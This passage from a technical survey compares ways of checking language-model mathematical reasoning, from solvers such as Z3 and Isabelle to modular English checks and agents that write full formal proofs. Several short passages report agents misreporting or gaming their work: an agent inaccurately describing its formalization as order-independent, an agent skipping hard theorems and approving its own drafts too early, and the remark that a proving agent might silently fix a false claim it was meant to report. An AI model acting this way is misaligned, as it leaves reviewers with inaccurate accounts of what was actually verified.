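VeriCoT passes 2 to 17 times as many solutions as the Isabelle method, mostly because it can add premises. When it can't, it passes at most 3.3% on any of the three tests. In tax law, the gap narrows if the model may revise a solution that fails. VeriCoT then passes 25.2% and the Isabelle method 19.6%. Answers that pass the Isabelle method are still right more often, 91.6% of the time against 85.5% for VeriCoT.

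In biomedicine, a pass from VeriCoT is weak evidence that an answer is right, since answers that pass are right only three percentage points more often than answers in general. These figures cover only final answers, so they don't show how often a step labelled "ungrounded" was really wrong.

Proof assistants can also have trouble with rule puzzles because many of these puzzles count any claim that can't be derived from the rules as false. Lean and Isabelle treat a claim as false only if its negation has a proof. When *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) translated 187 such questions into Lean, the results agreed with 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones.

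### Where the solver's language runs out

Some logical languages are decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a claim follows. Linear arithmetic is decidable, and it is enough for Betty's wallet problem once the known quantities are filled in. VeriCoT uses a larger language that allows rules like the premise about ages, which applies to every person and every year and uses functions for age and birth year. A language with rules of this kind is not decidable in general, so Z3 sometimes returns "unknown".

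Higher-order logic gives up decidability as well, but it can express much more in return. Proof by induction is a good example. Suppose a solution claims that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every natural number n. Z3 can check the claim for n = 5, and it can check the step from n to n + 1, which comes down to n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The principle that turns these pieces into a proof for every n is

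∀P. (P 0 ∧ (∀n. P n ⟶ P (n + 1))) ⟶ (∀n. P n)

Here P stands for any property of natural numbers. A first-order language can express the induction principle for one property at a time, but it can't express "for every P". Isabelle can state the principle once and apply it to any property. A program built around a solver can also work by induction, but someone has to trust that program to combine the pieces correctly.

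Much of analysis has the same form. The theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges is about all sequences, and a sequence is a function from the natural numbers to the reals. Linear arithmetic can't express the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², whose terms contain products of variables. Z3 has other procedures for such inequalities, but they don't extend to statements about all functions.

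### A language model with a calculator

Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, combine the logic solver Z3 with a language model's judgment. DeepSeek-V3 translates a solution into a notation based on first-order logic, labeling each statement as a fact, assumption, definition, theorem or conclusion and recording which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. It then judges every conclusion with help from Z3 and SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra.

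Recording which earlier statements each conclusion depends on keeps the checks short. If a solution has 20 statements and the model is given each one with all the earlier ones, its input totals 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 statements. Almost every conclusion in the data needed at most four premises, and with that limit the total is at most 20 × 4 = 80.

Unlike a proof assistant, Zhou and Zhang's system lets the language model fill gaps in the argument. When they had a model translate whole solutions into Coq, another proof assistant, fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Their own system was right 95.7% of the time when judging whether DeepSeek-V3's solutions to MATH problems were correct. A judge that accepted every solution would have been right 89.5% of the time, as was the same language model without the tools. On solutions from three weaker models, the tools raised the judge's accuracy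 by between 2.6 and 5 points.

On ProcessBench, the system's average F1 score was 74.1. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters averaged 78.3. It did much better than the system on GSM8K and slightly worse on OlympiadBench.

Because the language model gives the final verdict, an exact tool doesn't make the check exact. In a published example, the system has to decide whether x² < y follows from f(x) < 0, where

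f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

It factors the formula as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), uses Z3 to finish the argument, and reports that the claim is true. But the second factor should be x² − y − 1, and the claim is false. If x and y are both 0, then f(x) is −2, but x² < y is false because both sides are 0. The wrong factorization appears as the algebra tool's output, but SymPy should get this right, so the error may come from the language model that operates the tool or from the preparation of the example. Isabelle would have rejected the wrong factorization.

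### Modules in ordinary language

If a language model makes the final judgment anyway, the steps don't need formal notation. In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) compared several methods on logical arguments whose steps people had labelled. Language models detected unsound steps fairly well. Purely symbolic methods did worse, and a method that combined the two came closer to the language models' performance. Sadeddine and Suchanek still argue for transparent methods, because a reader can't inspect how a language model reached its verdict.

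Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give English proofs the structure of formal ones. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. Each module also lists the other modules it uses and the assumptions it inherits, and no module may depend on itself, directly or through other modules. The model then checks each module in a separate call, testing whether the argument establishes the conclusion if the cited modules are correct.

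One of their examples is a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The two claims are far apart in the long original and easy to confuse, but the module for the lemma gives the model both side by side.

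The format is mainly meant to keep each check short. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if no module is longer than L and inherited assumptions go back through at most D levels, the text needed for one check is at most a constant times L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof has. They expect shorter checks to be more accurate because language models tend to do worse on long inputs, but the theorem covers only the length.

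Another call to the model, the calibrator, compares the reported errors with the original solution. It discards objections that arose only from the rewriting or that don't matter, and marks the affected steps. The process can run several times, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it. This catches more errors but produces more false alarms. If each run had a 3% chance of flagging a certain sound step, eight independent runs would flag it about 22% of the time.

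### Three tests of the modules

The first test used the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini for every stage. After eight runs, the modules and a direct judge, which reads the whole solution at once, each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modules raised 28% fewer false alarms. In Barkallah and colleagues' plot of precision (the share of flagged steps that are really wrong) against recall (the share of wrong steps that are found), the modules' curve lies above the direct judge's. For verdicts on whole solutions, the modules had much better recall but not consistently better precision.

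The calibrator was essential. When it only copied the module verdicts onto the original steps, the method did worse than the direct judge. This may be partly because *Hard2Verify* counts every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. If an earlier step wrongly gives Betty's total as 90 dollars, a module that subtracts 90 from 100 is sound, but the benchmark would mark the step wrong. Someone checking single steps with Isabelle would see the same difference.

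Eight runs of the modular method take many more model calls than eight runs of the direct judge. A solution had about ten modules on average, and the model checks each one for correctness and for faithfulness to the original. With the rewriting and the calibrator, one run takes about 22 calls, while the direct judge takes one. Splitting up the work doesn't explain the improvement by itself. When the model judged each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, it took about 56 calls to find as many errors as the direct judge found in one.

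For a harder test, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. (According to an appendix, only 35 papers remained after further checks, which doesn't fit the rest of the description.) After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though the modules found more than the direct judge and raised fewer unmatched objections. Some of the unmatched objections may be real errors that the papers' authors never noticed, so the measured precision is only a lower limit. But an objection counts as a hit if it names the right lemma, even if it gives the wrong reason.

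The final test requires the right reason for each error found. It uses 16 proofs by AI systems from the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Referees had found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs and none that mattered in the other three. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the modules had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct judge. The difference in recall is encouraging, but it amounts to about three errors and could easily be chance.

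Running a judge again doesn't help much when it makes the same mistake each time. On the First Proof material, more runs raised the modules' recall only to 0.71 and barely raised the direct judge's. Using different models may not solve this either. In one set of runs by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs, although some of the reference labels were probably wrong.

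### Writing out the missing details

Sun doesn't ask the model to look for errors directly. The agent described earlier, which tracks the scope of assumptions, tries to expand each step into a more detailed argument for the same conclusion. It has to sort what it uses into three groups: statements from the proof (Γ), theorems from elsewhere (Σ), and routine rules (T). The step is valid if its claim a follows:

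Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a, using the rules in T

Isabelle would take the statements in Σ from its library, where they already have proofs. Sun's agent searches the web. For each theorem, it has to give a proof or a precise source and explain why the theorem applies.

Every step begins as "open". It becomes "verified" when the expanded argument is complete, and "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The agent reconsiders the supposed flaw before rejecting the proof. It also rejects a proof after five attempts in a row without progress. This is more careful than FoVer's rule, because failing to justify a step doesn't by itself make it "flawed".

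Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from the first round of First Proof. The table gives averages over three trials. Codex here is the version of GPT-5.4 that the agent runs on.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

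Rejecting all ten flawed proofs is a good result for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a false proof. But the simpler sentence-by-sentence method also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the test doesn't show that the detailed expansion improves overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that its training included material about these problems. A later version of the paper, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, more cautiously says only that the comparison "suggests" that the expansion is necessary.

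The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all depended on unstated conventions. Two of them divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, but experts in the field assume these entries are positive. Isabelle would reject the division step for the same reason, unless someone added the assumption to the theorem.

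### The methods side by side

The costs below come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the differences.

| Method | Who or what gives the verdict | Mathematics covered | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, as in FoVer | Isabelle's kernel, on a line the model wrote | whatever the loaded libraries define | about 3 seconds per step, with no further model calls | rejects a right step because its justification is too weak |
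| Lean, as in Safe | Lean's kernel, on a translated theorem | much of algebra and number theory, less geometry | about 8 model calls per translated step | the theorem differs from the step, or the prover fails |
| Z3, as in VeriCoT | the solver, on translated formulas and added premises | arithmetic and explicit rules, without a general principle of induction | several model calls per step and a solver run | rejects a right step as ungrounded, or accepts a false premise |
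| Zhou and Zhang's system | a language model that consults Z3 and SymPy | most school and competition problems | a translation, then model and tool calls for each conclusion | the model misuses a tool or misreads its result |
| Modules in English | a language model | anything a mathematician can write down | about 22 model calls per run for a competition solution | misses subtle errors and objects to harmless gaps |
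| Sun's agent | a language model with web search | the same | repeated attempts at every open step | rejects a valid proof that relies on an unstated convention |

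## If agents can write whole Isabelle proofs, why check single steps?

Most of the methods so far check the steps of an argument that a model has already written. By 2026, language models working as agents were also writing very long formal proofs in Isabelle. They edit files, run Isabelle, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours without help. If an agent can prove a theorem outright, checking the steps of an informal solution may seem unnecessary.

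### A topology textbook

*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalized seven chapters of a standard university textbook. The agents wrote all the code, 85,472 lines of Isabelle with 199 definitions and 806 proved results, in 24 working days in March and early April. The final version contains no `sorry`. About a quarter of the results correspond to numbered results in the book, and the rest are helper lemmas.

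ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions, the theorem statements and many of the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 then took over and eliminated the remaining 51 uses of `sorry`. Its instructions eventually required it to work like this:

1. Write the claims of the proof with `sorry` after every one, and run Isabelle to confirm that the skeleton is well formed.
2. Run Sledgehammer on all the claims in one pass, with ten seconds for each.
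3. Replace each `sorry` with the fastest proof that Sledgehammer found.
4. Break any claim that Sledgehammer couldn't prove into smaller claims, and repeat.

FoVer does something similar, but when a step fails, FoVer just labels it, while the agent keeps rewriting the proof until every claim passes.

The researchers arrived at this procedure after a lot of trouble. The models tended to write a proof method straight away, but Complex_Main adds thousands of rewriting rules, and a simple-looking `auto` could search for minutes without result. A script sent the agent the same short prompt whenever it stopped, and 635 of the 764 messages in Claude's phase were these prompts. A person sent the other 129, including 59 telling the agent to stop doing something. The most common corrections were about slow proof methods, but the agent also tended to skip hard theorems for easy ones.

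Claude's phase would have cost $8,895 at list prices. The researchers ran it on a subscription and paid about $160.

### Proved, but not quite the book

A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called the open sets, that meets certain conditions. The agents' definition left out the requirement that open sets be subsets of X, so it allows a topology on {0} in which {1} is open.

Bryant and colleagues say that no proved theorem is wrong, because each theorem's assumptions make up for the weak definitions. That explanation doesn't quite work here, because the assumption that something is a topology itself uses the weak definition. A weak definition is harmless in an assumption, since the theorem then covers all real topologies and some other collections too, but in a conclusion it makes the theorem weaker than it looks.

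Some of the formal statements also left out parts of the book's results. The formal Theorem 19.1 omits the condition that distinguishes the product topology from the similar box topology. The formal Lemma 23.1 only unfolds the definition of connectedness, while the book's lemma gives a different criterion for it. The human reviewers also listed Theorem 28.2 as missing, although the paper elsewhere reports a formal counterpart for every numbered result. The reviewers worked from a version three days older than the final one, so the agents may have added the theorem later.

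Isabelle can't detect faults like these, because each formal statement is true and has a valid proof. People found them by comparing the statements with the book. They estimate that an expert would need days rather than weeks to clean up the text.

### Formalizing a human proof and an AI proof

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when a person writes the original proof with what happens when a model does. The paper studies the algorithm that chooses which type annotations Isabelle includes when it prints a formula. The text needs enough annotations that reading it back gives the same formula, but unnecessary ones make it hard to read. The algorithm had no precise specification or correctness proof, and an optimization in it sometimes dropped a necessary annotation.

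A human expert and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 independently wrote pen-and-paper proofs that the algorithm keeps all the type information and leaves no annotation that could be removed. A second agent then formalized both proofs in Isabelle.

| | Human proof | AI proof |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper version | about five days of human work | $70, two hours of computing and a day of human review |
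| Cost of formalizing it | $139 | $140 |
| Lines of Isabelle | 1,938 | 2,071 |
| Rounds of formalization | 2 | 3 |

The costs and lengths are nearly the same, but the AI proof required more human feedback, possibly in part because the human expert wrote with formalization in mind.

Both formalizations were free of `sorry` after the first round, so the reviewers could concentrate on whether the formal statements matched the paper. The first formalization of the AI proof established the main results only in an abstract setting and never applied them to the algorithm's actual output. The agent also described the formalization as independent of the order in which the algorithm processes annotations, although the formalization fixed one order. The reviewers objected repeatedly, but the mismatch is still in the final version.

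The first formalization of the human proof had one serious problem. The agent assumed certain properties of a function before defining it, which could have allowed a contradiction, though the agent hadn't exploited this. It fixed the problem in the second round.

Kappelmann and colleagues say that formalization validated the AI's proof sketches. That seems right for the theorems and the general approach, but it's less clear for the argument as written, because the second agent filled in missing details and improved the structure.

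Formalization also wouldn't have caught one of the worst mistakes. The AI's first paper draft stated the minimality result in a way that made it vacuously true, and Isabelle would have accepted a proof of that statement. A human reviewer noticed the mistake before formalization began. In later rounds the agent also reviewed its own drafts and caught some logical errors, but it approved the drafts well before the human reviewer did.

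### Step verdicts inside a proof search

An agent usually can't write a long proof correctly in one go, so it relies on checks of parts of the proof. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes Isabellm, which is designed to run on a laptop and checks proofs one command at a time. The program gives a language model the current goal, and the model proposes commands, typically three to eight. For each command, the program builds a small Isabelle file from the commands accepted so far, the new command and a final `sorry`. If Isabelle reports no error, the program reads how many subgoals remain. It keeps the candidates with the fewest subgoals and prompts the model for the next commands, until no subgoals remain or time runs out.

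These verdicts mean something different from a verdict on a `have` line, because the commands work backwards, replacing a goal with subgoals that would be enough to prove it. Suppose the goal is that a natural number n is either 0 or greater than 0, and the model proposes to prove that n = 0. Isabelle accepts the command, because n = 0 would be enough. But the new subgoal is false when n is 1, so a valid step has led the search to a dead end. Isabellm can run Quickcheck and Nitpick to discard such dead ends.

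Hou gives examples but no overall success rate. In one, Isabellm proves that multiplying each of the n numbers in a list by c multiplies their product by cⁿ, a lemma Sledgehammer couldn't prove. A second part of the system writes an Isar outline with gaps, uses the search to fill them, and tries to repair whatever fails. The repairs rarely work beyond trivial cases. But language models wrote all of Isabellm's code and struggled to implement the repair procedure as Hou had designed it, so these failures are weak evidence against repair in general.

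He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested a similar search on a much larger scale. Their theorems come from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification in Isabelle took about 20 person-years. They built an interface that lets a program run single commands, save the state of a proof and return to it later. A small model, trained on 181,887 examples of a proof state and the next command, proposes 128 commands for each state. If Isabelle rejects a command, the program tries a different method or a similarly named fact. If the whole search fails, the program runs Sledgehammer on the 16 most promising states.

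Filtering matters because most branches are useless. For a theorem about adding machine integers, the model proposed 8,445 commands. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and counterexamples ruled out 52.3% of the rest, which left about 2,250 worth pursuing.

The system proved 2,167 theorems. The success rate reported by He and colleagues is 77.6%, but their count of 692 unproved theorems would make it 75.8%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose original human proofs were longer than ten lines.

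DeepSeek v3.2, a general model, proved 5.5% of a sample of 200 theorems by itself and 12.5% with the search. Showing it similar proofs and relevant facts raised this to 33.0%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52.0%. The specially trained model, with the search and Sledgehammer, proved 70.0%. Step verdicts helped, but a large part of the improvement came from information about the project's own lemmas and methods.

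AutoReal, another system for seL4, doesn't use step verdicts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write each proof in full before Isabelle checks any of it. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660, or 51.7%. This result isn't directly comparable with the tree search's, because the theorems were different and AutoReal received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proofs.

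An error in Isabelle also doesn't necessarily mean that the mathematics is wrong. In the tree search's logs for 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, about 70% of the 7.77 million commands it tried caused an error. In 60% of those errors, the model had cited a fact that Isabelle couldn't find. A search can try another command, but a step checker that treats every error as a mathematical mistake would label all of these commands "incorrect".

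### Proofs that nobody has read

Complete formal proofs now exist for some results at the frontier of mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient algorithm can do it. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on an agent for formalizing research mathematics, mentions a complete formalization of Fermat's last theorem by Anthropic.

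OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture together with 371 other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. A Lean version is especially useful in that situation, because mathematicians can rely on the theorem before they understand the argument.

Some of the results had no Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of sign errors and patched 14, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). A sign error is a mistake in a single step, so a step check could in principle find it without a formal version of the whole paper.

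### Proving a theorem and judging an argument for it

One advantage of a complete proof over a set of step verdicts is that Isabelle also checks how the steps fit together, which catches open assumptions and missing cases.

The other advantage is that people have much less to compare with the original. The topology text contains over 16,000 `have` lines, but a reader who only wants to rely on the theorems needs to check only their statements and the definitions they use. If an agent mistranslated an intermediate claim from the book but still completed the proof, the theorem holds anyway. A step check of an English solution, by contrast, requires every translated step to be faithful.

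However, proving a theorem is a different task from judging a particular argument for it. An agent can prove that G follows from Γ using any valid derivation, but to judge an argument it has to test the steps the author took.

An agent given the square-root exercise and the bad solution in which two errors cancel can ignore the solution and write three correct lines. Isabelle will accept them, and the solution's two false claims will go unnoticed.

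The seL4 experiments show that two proofs of the same theorem can be very different. One lemma about memory faults has a one-line human proof that uses five lemmas prepared for the purpose, while the tree search found a 29-step proof that uses none of them. AutoReal's proofs differed from the human ones for 93.55% of the 341 theorems it proved, though some of these differences may be small.

Isabelle checks a proof's commands but not the model's explanation of them, so it can accept a proof whose explanation is wrong. AutoReal writes an explanation in English next to each command. The researchers read the explanations for all 670 steps of its successful proofs, all of which Isabelle had accepted, and found that 94 (14%) were wrong or irrelevant. Most of these accompanied `done`, a command that only closes a finished proof, so they are less worrying than the total suggests.

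Whether single steps need checking depends on what the proof is for. The developers of an operating system want to know that the theorem holds, so any valid proof will do. A teacher marking a solution, or someone training a model to reason correctly, needs to know whether the argument itself is correct.

Step checks are also useful when the agent can't prove the theorem. If eight of a solution's nine steps pass, the one that fails is a good place to start looking for a mistake. Such partial success is common in harder mathematics. In the ProofGap tests, even the best model proved far more steps than theorems.

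### What each approach costs

The formalizations of the annotation algorithm cost about 7 cents per line, and the formalization of the topology text cost about 10 cents per line at list prices, not counting ChatGPT's phase. He and colleagues' tree search cost about $4.10 per theorem with commercial models. With their own small model, a successful proof took 139 minutes on average, but a few very slow proofs raised that average considerably, and 58% took less than ten minutes.

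FoVer's 3 seconds per step looks very small compared with this, but it excludes the time needed to write the Isar proof, and the steps are mostly school arithmetic. Checking an agent's finished proof is also quick. The topology project's rules required every build to finish within 120 seconds, with the earlier chapters compiled in advance.

So most of the expense comes from producing formal text that Isabelle can accept, and checking an English solution also requires producing some. None of these papers reports the cost of checking an English solution's steps in Isabelle, so it isn't clear how much cheaper that would be than having an agent prove the theorem.

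### Keeping the original argument

An agent could also be made to follow the original argument step by step, much as ProofFlow does. *AIProver* aims to preserve a proof's reasoning as well as the meaning of its theorem. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which formalizes whole research papers, follows the dependencies among a paper's theorems. This constraint is looser, because an agent could respect those dependencies and still prove each theorem in its own way.

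The procedure from the topology project could be adapted for judging solutions. The agent would write each claim of the solution as a `have` line with `sorry`, then try to prove the claims one at a time without changing them. It could add any number of smaller claims underneath. If it could not prove a claim, it would search for a counterexample or try to prove the negation. If a claim was true but took 300 lines to prove, the author would probably have skipped something.

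This would check each step and, if all of them passed, produce a complete proof. A smaller proof language such as MiniLang might make the lines easier to write. But the agent would still have to translate the solution's claims into Isabelle, and it might correct a false claim instead of reporting it, because its task is to finish the proof.
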